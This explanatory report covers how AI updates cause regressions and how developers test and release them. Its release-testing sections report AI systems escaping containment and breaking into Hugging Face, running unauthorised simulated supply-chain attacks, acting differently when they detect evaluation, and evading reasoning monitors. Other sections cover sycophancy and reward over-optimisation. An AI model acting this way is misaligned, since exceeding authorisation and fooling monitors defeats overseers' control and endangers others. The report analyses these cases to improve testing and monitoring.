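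Yan's team tried essentially the same penalty on larger image classifiers. It reduced the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 5.7% on one dataset but raised it from 7.8% to 11.1% on another. Training the new model on which answers to get right was not enough, so the team also trained it to imitate how the old model reached its answers.

Their method builds on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the scores another gives to every possible answer. Ordinary distillation copies the old model's mistakes as well as its successes. Yan's version, focal distillation, trains the new model to match the old one on every example, but gives six times the weight to examples the old model got right. The table shows the results of training the same small design twice on the same images.

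| Training method | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Sixteen models with averaged outputs, for both old and new versions | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips and added only 0.18 points to the error rate. Averaging many models worked even better because their quirks partly cancel out, but running sixteen models takes about sixteen times as much compute. *ELODI* (2022) is designed to achieve a similarly low flip rate with a single model.

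Focal distillation reduced accuracy much more in another test, where the update offered a real improvement and the new model had a larger design and more training data. It lowered the negative flip rate from 3.56% to 2.34% but raised the error rate from 23.8% to 28.6%. For every 1,000 images, it prevented about 12 negative flips and caused about 48 more errors overall. Few developers would accept that trade unless a new failure did far more harm than an old one.

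MUSCLE, Apple's method, applies a similar idea to language models. It is designed for companies that adapt a general model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights. When the general model changes, the company trains a new adapter as usual, and MUSCLE then trains it further on the same task. This further training keeps the adapter close to the ordinary new version where the adapter predicts the next piece of text correctly, and moves it towards the old version where it is wrong.

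| Update | Task | Accuracy: old → ordinary update → MUSCLE | Negative flips: ordinary update → MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Choosing a continuation | 72.7% → 72.9% → 79.5% | 10.3% → 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Choosing a continuation | 69.8% → 78.0% → 77.9% | 3.1% → 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | School mathematics | 30.0% → 48.2% → 50.7% | 5.9% → 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | School mathematics | 3.4% → 30.0% → 27.0% | 2.01% → 1.97% |

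The headline result is the 40% reduction in the first row. MUSCLE helped most when the old and new versions were about equally accurate. In the last row, the old model got almost everything wrong, so there was little to preserve, and imitating it lowered accuracy by 3 points.

Some of the 40% reduction reflects higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to fail where the old version succeeded. Yan and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the negative flip rate by the rate that would occur if the two versions made their mistakes independently. For the airline, independent mistakes would break 15% of the 800 old successes, or 120 requests, so the 60 actual flips are 50% of the expected number. By this measure, MUSCLE reduced the Llama figure from about 52% to 41%, or by about a fifth. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the final model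 combined knowledge from both versions.

They also argue that consistency matters when both versions are wrong. In the airline's example, 90 requests fail in both March and April. If agents know that the assistant always forgets the airport tax on certain tickets, they can add it themselves, but they would not be prepared for a new mistake on the same tickets. Because MUSCLE moves towards the old version wherever its own answer is wrong, it can preserve familiar errors as well as correct answers. It might also carry over the old model's biases, but Echterhoff's team did not investigate this.

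MUSCLE did not test updates that change how a model divides text into pieces, as the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 did. Companies that rent a model can't use these training methods themselves. Developers also need to know which of the old answers were correct, and approvals from agents who trust the AI too much are a poor guide to that.

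## Does repeated refinement make systems more reliable?

Even if a company prevents most negative flips, its system may still be unreliable. A reliable system succeeds consistently on the same kind of task, across repeated attempts and small changes in conditions, and an average score doesn't measure that consistency.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose the airline's assistant handles 90% of refund requests correctly. If every request has the same 90% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting eight in a row right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of getting eight in a row right, the assistant would need a success rate of about 98.7% on each request.

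Another assistant might always succeed on nine kinds of request and always fail on a tenth. If all ten are equally common, its average is also 90%. But a passenger who makes one of the nine easy requests eight times will get eight correct answers.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a consistency score. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. A task scores 1 when the system always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 when the system succeeds half the time. The first assistant's overall score is 0.64 and the second's is 1.

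A useful update can lower the consistency score. If the assistant goes from always failing on group bookings to succeeding 50% of the time, its consistency on them falls from 1 to 0 even though it has improved. An engineer needs both the success rate and the consistency score to see what happened.

### Early rounds of feedback at Anthropic and Meta

Some of the best early evidence for repeated refinement comes from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that the company's reward models were least reliable on the best replies, probably because the training data contained so few of them. Anthropic therefore had its best current chatbots write new replies and asked crowdworkers to compare them. It added these comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models and chatbots, and repeated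 the process.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained only on the original data. But it had also learned from about 20% more data, with better training settings and a reward model that could process twice as much text. To rule out these explanations, Bai and colleagues trained two chatbots with identical settings and equally large datasets, one on about 44,000 of the original comparisons and the other on an even mixture of original comparisons and comparisons involving replies from improved versions. Crowdworkers again preferred the chatbot trained with the newer comparisons.

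This is good evidence that fresh feedback on a model's own recent replies is more useful than the same amount of old feedback. The evidence covers only which replies people found more helpful, and the team did not test whether the chatbot succeeded more consistently on repeated attempts. The reward models also failed to predict how much improvement crowdworkers saw.

Earlier in the project, refinement had led many of the team's chatbots to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful of two replies, so the chatbots learned what to avoid but not how to answer a sensitive question well. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

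*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes how Meta refined its openly available model of the same name over five rounds. In each round, a model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the team fine-tuned on the chosen answers. The third version learned only from answers the second had written. It was better overall but worse at writing rhyming poems.

The team noticed the decline in rhyming by reading the model's output. In later rounds, the team added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures, so readers can't tell how much rhyming declined or recovered.

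Comparisons between Llama 2 and ChatGPT show how much a result can depend on the judge. GPT-4 preferred the final Llama 2's answers more than 60% of the time. On a different set of about 4,000 prompts, which included no coding or reasoning, human raters were nearly evenly split. They preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of cases and called 31.5% ties, which leaves 32.5% for ChatGPT.

Several things besides the number of rounds changed between versions of Llama 2. Meta collected more human judgements, trained new reward models and, after the fourth round, added another kind of reinforcement learning. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow* that the data and training details behind Anthropic's and Meta's results are not fully public. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the rounds while changing one thing at a time.

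Developers have since modified the method. For Llama 3, Meta usually took new answers from the best version of the previous round or from the version best at a particular skill, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Using the version best at a skill could help preserve that skill if the best overall version has partly lost it. The developers of Seed1.5-VL, a model that works with images and text, kept only answers that software had verified as correct. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) claims consistent improvements over four rounds. The developers also added harder prompts and filtered out faults such as endless repetition, so verification may not explain all of the improvement.

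### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis offer a different kind of evidence because crashes can be counted. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Its human benchmark uses mileage data and police-reported crashes for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, regardless of who was at fault.

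The company has since published figures covering 170 million miles, more than 220 million miles, and about 271 million miles across its five areas through June 2026.

| Miles covered | Crashes with serious injury or death | Crashes in which an airbag deployed |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 92% fewer than the human benchmark | 83% fewer |
| More than 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer |
| About 271 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer |

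The latest figure in the middle column is based on only about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark, so the column's apparent steady improvement is uncertain. One more serious crash would have lowered the reduction by nearly two percentage points. The airbag figure is based on about 78 crashes, compared with a predicted 435, and it barely changed.

Each total also includes all the earlier miles, which makes a recent change hard to see. If the rate of airbag crashes had doubled after 220 million miles, the reported reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79% by 271 million miles. Judging whether newer versions drive better than older ones would require separate figures for each version on comparable roads.

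Waymo's record is strong evidence that a system can keep its crash rate far below the human benchmark while its software changes. It doesn't show that the changes caused the low rate, since Waymo also expanded to new areas. A system with a low overall crash rate can still have a specific fault, such as the one that led to Waymo's school-bus recall.

### More correct answers and more wrong ones

Average success can also rise while a system becomes harder to trust. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Some were raw models, with only their initial training. Developers had tuned the others to follow instructions, often with human feedback. The researchers gave the models sums, anagrams, geography and science questions and practical text-editing tasks, using 15 phrasings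 for each kind of task. They classed every reply as correct, wrong or avoidant (not answering the question).

Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but also more wrong ones, because they avoided answering much less often. For example, out of 100 questions, a raw model might get 40 right, get 20 wrong and avoid 40, while a tuned model gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and avoids 5. Counting both wrong and avoided answers as failures, 88% of the tuned model's failures are wrong answers, compared with 33% of the raw model's.

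Many of the raw models' non-answers were irrelevant text, so tuning hadn't necessarily removed a habit of admitting ignorance. Even so, users can see that irrelevant text isn't an answer, but they may not notice a plausible mistake. In a separate experiment, people checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as difficult.

The researchers also looked for tasks easy enough for a user to trust the model completely, and found almost none. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and still made mistakes on easy ones. But tuned models gave steadier results when the wording of a question changed, which is a gain in reliability.

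Zhou and colleagues compared different models, many of which differed in size as well as training, instead of following one product through its updates. Nine of the tuned models had a raw counterpart with the same initial training, which helped isolate the effect of tuning. The models date from 2020 to 2023, and none used elaborate reasoning or outside tools. The researchers later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because these examples were selected, they show that the problem still exists but not how common it is.

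### Two years of AI agents

More recently, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. One test, GAIA, had 165 tasks involving web searches and files. The other, from τ-bench, had 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds.

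The team ran each task five times, then tried it with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that sometimes failed. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work. Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose considerably more.

| Aspect of reliability | What happened in newer models |
|---|---|
| Getting the same result on every attempt | Remained low, with little improvement |
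| Coping with failed tools or altered formats | Most models already did well |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Stating confidence that matches the success rate | Clear improvement |
| Being more confident in successes than in failures | Improved on airline tasks but not on GAIA |
| Following the rules in airline tasks | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common |

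The two rows about confidence measure different abilities. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always says it is 80% sure has confidence that exactly matches its success rate, but its user still can't tell which tasks to check.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also contribute, because a small model that always fails a hard task gets a perfect consistency score on it, while a larger model that sometimes succeeds does not.

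The study found small gains partly because of how the team calculated overall reliability. The team left rule-following out of the total because an average can hide a rare disaster, but rule-following was one of the aspects that improved most. The study also covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each. The 15 models differ in size, initial training and much else, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of human feedback in particular.

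Some apparent unreliability comes from errors in the tests. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the airline test's original 50 tasks. When Rabanser's team removed those tasks, the agents' stated confidence matched their results better. Some agents had been confident in correct answers that the test marked as wrong.

Newer models can also look excellent in one run and fail completely in another. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models three times each on automating part of medical assessment. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely in at least one run. A company that tested such a model only once could easily have chosen it as the best.

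### What happens to the reward over several rounds?

Comparisons between released models can't separate the effect of repeated feedback from the effects of other changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) isolates the effect of repeated feedback by simulating four rounds of it. The paper examines over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the score a reward model gives after the quality that score is supposed to estimate has begun to fall.

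A reward model with 7 billion weights replaced human raters, so the researchers could always measure the "true" quality of a reply. In each round, a small chatbot wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and the reward model chose the better reply in each pair. A much smaller reward model learned from these choices, and the researchers trained the chatbot to get higher scores from it.

In the first round, heavy training drove true quality down sharply, to below zero on the team's scale. With fresh comparisons in each round, the small reward model agreed more closely with the large one, and over-optimisation shrank. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

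Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original chatbot was also much safer than continuing from the previous version. When each round continued from the previous version, the chatbot over-optimised again in the second round, and further feedback in the third and fourth did not raise its average true score above zero.

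Starting from a blend of the old and new chatbots' weights produced steady improvement on average, but it didn't repair the worst-damaged chatbots either. The next update may therefore fail to correct a bad one.

The results fit what happened at Anthropic and Meta. Both restarted from an earlier model in each round, Anthropic kept its old comparisons, and Meta brought back answers from earlier versions after its model lost rhyming ability. But Wolf's simulation used small models and a rater whose preferences never changed. Real users get used to a system, and their reactions may change as they do.

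### A model that learned every night

Four or five rounds are few for a product that may change every day. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed 127 runs of nightly learning, most lasting between two weeks and a year. The shopping experiments used a version of the Qwen3 language model with 0.6 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone. Each day, the model attempted 30 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. A judge decided which attempts were good, and at night software fine-tuned the model's adapter on those.

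Regular tests also scored the model from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched the requests in 50 shopping tasks that were never part of its training. Its score started at about 13. The first experiment compared several judges over 14 days, with five runs planned for each judge.

| Who judged the attempts | Average score on day 7 | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The store's record of the true outcome | 62 | 63 |
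| The model itself, without the user's reaction | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |

Runs without learning were at 14 on day 14. When Kongsilp used error-free readings of the simulated users' verdicts, the average was 42, but individual runs ranged from 14 to 61.

Kongsilp ran the self-judging model five more times for a year, with the user's reaction visible, to see whether it would recover. The average score rose from 15 to a peak of 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five runs at zero. One run trained on true outcomes scored 64 after two weeks and never fell below 55 after that. None of four adapter designs, including two that froze earlier learning, prevented the decline over two weeks.

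Almost all of the gain in these scores came from learning to finish an order, which is a narrower skill than the scores suggest. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of permitted steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it completed a purchase in 99%. The average quality of a purchase was 67 before training and 63 after. A small model might gain and lose the routine of completing a purchase more easily than the judgement needed for a disputed refund.

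#### Learning from polite customers

Kongsilp then built a separate model to read users' reactions and kept it fixed during each run, so the shopping model could not influence its judgments. The first version worked fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly. Four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, after learning from at most seven attempts each.

More realistic users caused trouble because they were polite about failures. In one case, a shopper wanted men's loafers and the model bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second version of the reader gave this reaction the top score, and the failed attempt became a training example. Three of the five runs with this version trained on one to three such failures and fell to between 0 and 3 after one night.

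Kongsilp's third version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if it wasn't. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth learned from a single polite give-up on its first night, and its score fell to zero.

The four successful runs then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their training examples were failures. Strictness had limited them to about two examples a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the runs trained on true outcomes. This scarcity may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp did not test that by limiting a true-outcome run to two examples a day.

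#### When the customer can't see the result

In the shopping experiments, simulated users knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also tested customer service with τ²-bench, which stores the result in a database that the customer never sees. The model practised airline and retail tasks for 30 days and was also tested on telecoms tasks, which it never practised.

Customers often sincerely thanked the model for work it hadn't done. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations the reader accepted for training were failures. The table shows the average share of test tasks that a model with 1.7 billion weights completed before and after the 30 days.

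| Test tasks | Trained on true outcomes | Trained on customers' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, practised | 28% → 35% | 25% → 2% |
| Retail, practised | 11% → 6% | 11% → 3% |
| Telecoms, not practised | 32% → 10% | 33% → 8% |
| All tasks | 23% → 13% | 23% → 4% |

Even correct examples lowered the overall score. About three-quarters of them came from airline tasks, because the model succeeded on those more often, and it may have specialised in airline work at the expense of other tasks. This explanation is tentative because there were only three runs of each kind and no runs without learning for comparison. Kongsilp treats changes of less than about 10 points as noise, which includes the airline gain and the retail loss in the true-outcome runs, but not the fall in telecoms.

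#### How far the results can be trusted

Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, the share of failures among the training examples correlated at −0.81 with the final score. This is partly circular, because a model that has stopped buying anything can only produce failures. The first night gives a cleaner comparison because the runs started with similar skills. Among 20 runs that used one of the readers, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those had final scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 finished below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

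The study is a single-author preprint that used very small models and simulated users. Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers, and built the third reader after seeing how the second failed. The third reader's instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers shopper's polite goodbye, so its success in the same store is weaker evidence than it looks.

Unlike the true-outcome runs, the runs with other judges let the model retry a rejected attempt and trained it on pairs of failed and improved attempts. That extra training could explain some of the gap. A larger model might judge itself better, and a company would probably not let a product decline for a year. The experiments still show that training with the same judge can improve a model for several rounds and later ruin it.

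### What separates lasting gains from decline?

No study varied everything that might explain the difference, so comparisons between them can only suggest an answer.

Learning from verified outcomes has the clearest support. In the shopping experiments, it was the only approach that kept its gains for a year, although only one run lasted that long. But it didn't protect the wider set of customer-service skills. Anthropic's chatbot improved without verified outcomes because crowdworkers could compare its replies directly. People's judgement seems most useful when they can see what they are judging, which a τ²-bench customer could not.

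The favourable results mostly cover only a few rounds of refinement. Meta reported five rounds, Seed1.5-VL had four, and Cursor's A/B gains came from one version of a product that can change every five hours. If Kongsilp had stopped after a week, self-judging would have looked like a success. But the number of rounds alone is a poor measure of how much a system has been trained, because one of Wolf's rounds contained 6,000 training steps, while one of Kongsilp's nights had at most 40.

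Breadth of data probably matters more when tasks are more varied. Each night, Kongsilp's model continued from the previous night's adapter and trained on only its 150 most recent examples, each usually a single step of a task. This worked in the store, where every task was similar, as long as the outcomes were true. In customer service, it may have let airline examples crowd out the rest. Wolf's results support keeping old data and restarting from an earlier model, but nobody has tested whether that would have prevented Kongsilp's year-long decline.

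People also caught faults that a rising score concealed. Meta's researchers noticed the bad rhymes, and Anthropic's noticed the constant advice to seek therapy. Nobody stepped in during Kongsilp's runs, although the regular tests showed the self-judging model getting worse from the second week. An engineer watching those tests could have restored the version from day 6 and kept most of the gain. The tests detected the decline because they used the true outcome, which the model's own judgement had missed. The airline could build a similar test for refunds from its payment records, but it has no record of whether a passenger received good advice.

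## Which tests and release rules catch unintended changes?

The airline could use payment records to test whether an update mishandles refunds, provided that engineers run the test before release and can stop the update if it fails. Developers usually put a new version through several checks, roughly in the order shown in this table. The later checks expose more people to the new version.

| Check | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
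|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Loss of a behaviour the set covers | Anything the set doesn't ask about |
| Expert trial | Odd behaviour that nobody had listed | Rare faults and small shifts in frequency |
| Automated comparison of old and new answers | Frequent differences on the chosen prompts | Differences on other prompts |
| Trial on a small share of users | Changes that users notice and react to | Pleasant or invisible faults |
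| Staged release | Common faults, before they reach everyone | Rare or slow harm |
| Monitoring | Movement in a number that someone tracks | Faults that move no tracked number |
| Rollback | Nothing, but it ends a known fault | Harm already done |

### Fixed tests mostly cover past failures

A fixed test set gives every version the same questions, so scores are easy to compare. If the airline's set were a random sample of 1,000 requests, a fault affecting one request in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of turning up. But if the engineers wrote the questions and didn't think of cancelled flights, they have no chance of finding a fault that affects only those requests, however often they run the test.

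Developers often add a test after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, which matters because a model that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 37% chance of passing 100 attempts in a row.

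A good result on one test may not carry over to another. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older models to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks without authorisation. Such attacks tamper with software that other people install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, without OpenAI's filters against hacking, Astra carried them out in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. OpenAI's new test used different scenarios from AISI's, so both results can be right. An engineer who had seen only OpenAI's result might have concluded that the problem was solved.

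Reusing a test also makes it less informative. Suppose the airline trains 20 candidates that are all 85% accurate and make their mistakes independently. On 1,000 questions, the best of them will score about 87% by luck. If the engineers always release the highest scorer, they will report a two-point improvement even though passengers still get 85% accuracy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of jailbreaks, health advice, false statements in cases that users had flagged, and deception in coding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, repeats most of the list but replaces "Coding Deception" with "Blocker Deception", which also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). If Blocker Deception is a new test rather than a new name, OpenAI must also run it on older models to tell whether an update made the behaviour worse.

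Scores also become harder to compare if the new version is better at recognising tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could score higher without behaving any better in ordinary use.

### What experts add

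Experts can pursue anything that looks odd, including behaviour no test covers. Suppose 20 of them each hold 50 conversations with the airline's candidate, which goes wrong once in 500 conversations. Together they have an 86% chance of seeing the fault at least once. But they will probably see it only a few times, and each may dismiss it as chance unless they compare notes. The people who decide on the release also have to take testers' impressions seriously, which OpenAI failed to do when testers found the sycophantic GPT-4o slightly off.

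Outside evaluators are more independent, but they can disagree about what an update changed. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own tests of skills relevant to biological threats suggested very little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some improvements and some losses.

### Comparing the old and new versions' answers

Engineers can also give both versions the same prompts and have software look for differences, so nobody has to specify in advance which behaviours to check. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues describe a method of this kind in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (May 2026).

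The method first groups prompts on related subjects. Both versions answer every prompt under the same settings, so any consistent difference comes from the models. The software then sets aside some prompts from each group. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers to the remaining prompts and writes one hypothesis about how the versions differ. For the airline, the hypothesis might be that the April version is less likely to mention cash refunds.

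A hypothesis can fit 20 pairs by accident, so the next step is a blinded test on the prompts the software set aside. A second language model receives the hypothesis and one answer, without being told which version wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one version and not the other. If the hypothesis is useful, answers from the two versions should get different scores. Pope and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the version described gets a higher score than one from the other version. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

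Testing many hypotheses produces false alarms. If the two versions were identical, about seven of 135 hypotheses would pass by chance at the usual 5% level. The team corrects for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each hypothesis has a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as clear a separation if there were no real difference. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 135, the second with twice that limit, the third with three times, and so on. It accepts every hypothesis up to the last one that meets its limit. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should then be false alarms.

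Pope and colleagues tested whether the method could recover a known change by instructing a copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas. They ran each comparison four times and looked at the hypotheses from prompts about the other 35 personas. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the blinded test, with an AUC of 0.94. Another language model judged that about 65% of the prompt groups led to a hypothesis that matched the persona. Its judgements agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other. Every run produced at least one match. The hypotheses that didn't match usually described a related but vaguer trait.

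Rates for an ordinary update would probably be lower. The team chose personas that show up clearly in free text and added them by prompting rather than training. An instruction to adopt a persona can affect nearly every answer, while many side effects of an update appear only on certain subjects.

The method's results varied more on three openly available models with real changes to their weights. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

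| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Text to complete about people and other subjects (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ten edits had the most surprising side effects. One of the edited facts concerned the capital of Albania, and the edited model brought up Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics in response to unrelated prompts. It often described entertainers as political figures. A conventional test that recorded only yes-or-no answers to statements about personality and values showed almost no change. The model whose knowledge of Harry Potter had been removed gave vaguer and less accurate completions about other subjects, but only one of the three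 collections of prompts showed this clearly.

The choice of prompts would matter just as much to the airline. Suppose the April version mentions the cash refund in 71% of replies about cancelled flights, down from 96%. A perfect judge using only that clue would reach an AUC of about 0.63. In the team's case studies, the weakest hypotheses that passed had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.62, so the method might detect the change if prompts about cancelled flights formed their own group. If they made up 5% of a larger group about refunds, the AUC would fall to about 0.51 and the method would almost certainly miss the change.

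Pope and colleagues accept that their method can miss rare failures and ones that only a hostile user would provoke. The method also judges single replies, so it can't detect a change that develops over a conversation. A hypothesis that passes may combine several claims, some of them wrong, and a person still has to decide whether the difference is harmful. But testing costs only about 9 cents per hypothesis, or around $18 for the 200 in each row of the table, so an engineer could run it on every update.

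### Can a model report its own changes?

Engineers could also ask the new version about its behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained a model to say whether it would have answered differently without a hint, using training examples drawn from the original version's behaviour. As the model's behaviour drifted during training, its explanations tended to change with it rather than keep describing the original version.

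Guo's team looked at cases where the original and trained versions of the model behaved differently. The trained model's explanations matched its own current behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements that could depend on whether the user told a story in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that could depend on the user's stated role. This worked only when a penalty kept the trained model fairly close to the original. The team also reports that explanations continued to match behaviour while other training was changing it, without any new examples.

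The explanations seem to draw partly on the same computation as the answers. When the researchers altered the model's internal numbers at various points, the effects on its answers and on its explanations had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty.

So far, the airline can learn little from this that it couldn't learn more directly. The model answers a question about one named influence, such as a hint, and doesn't list what has changed since March. An engineer who already suspects that influence can remove it from the prompt and see whether the answer changes. The result for refusals, which involved free conversation, was also not far above 50%.

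### From a small trial to full release

A developer can simulate a release before trying it on the public. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a simulation, based on the company's internal use of Codex, that was meant to forecast misbehaviour. But staff at an AI company are not typical users, so a public trial can still reveal something new.

An A/B test can miss a fault even when users encounter it. Suppose the April version handles 5% of the airline's 200,000 monthly replies, or 10,000, and 1% of those 10,000 concern cancelled flights. Of these 100 replies, 29 leave out the cash refund, compared with 4 in March. Anyone who read all 100 would notice. But if 2% of affected passengers press thumbs-down, the 25 extra omissions will add an average of only half a thumbs-down.

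In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to more and more people and stops if something goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A staged release limits the damage from common faults but can miss rare ones. If a system gives 200,000 replies a month, a one-month stage at 1% covers 2,000 of them. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 replies has only an 18% chance of appearing in that stage, but would occur about 20 times a month after full release. A stage that lasts days also can't reveal problems that show up weeks later, such as a refund that never arrived. The first users are often chosen customers instead of a random sample, so comparing them with everyone else can be misleading.

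After release, engineers depend on monitoring, and they need time to act on an alert. Mint describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. In that time, the airline's assistant would write about 700 replies.

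An update can also make monitoring less effective. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read the reasoning a model writes while it works. A monitor that was adequate for the old version therefore needs retesting with the new one.

If monitoring reveals a serious fault, engineers can roll back the update, but that doesn't recover refunds already paid in error or remove the faulty version's conversations from the log. The fault could return if the airline later trains on those conversations, so every logged reply needs a label showing which version wrote it.

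### How ten approvals can add up to decline

No test can prove that two versions are equally good, so a developer has to accept some margin of error. Suppose the airline approves any update that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces. Ten updates that are each one point worse would all pass, and accuracy would fall from 85% to 75%. If the airline compared every update with the original March version instead, it would reject the second one for being two points worse, and accuracy would stay at 84%.

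Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it in software updated after approval, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulations, a version could not be more than 5 points worse than the version it was compared with on either sensitivity (ill people identified) or specificity (healthy people cleared), and it had to be better on at least one.

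They then simulated a manufacturer whose updates each made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. The following results assume that both measures start at 90%.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| After one update | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| After two updates | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| After ten updates | 83.75% | 83.75% |

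Each update meets the standard when compared with the version just before it, but after two updates the software is worse than the original on both measures. In the simulation, this happened consistently under a policy of testing only against the latest version.

Testing only against the original prevents software from sinking far below its starting point, but it doesn't protect later improvements. Feng's team simulated versions that improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. Once the software was much better than the original, almost any later version could pass, including one that lost most of the gains. Testing only against the original had the worst error rate and average performance of the policies the team compared in detail, and behaved much like approving everything.

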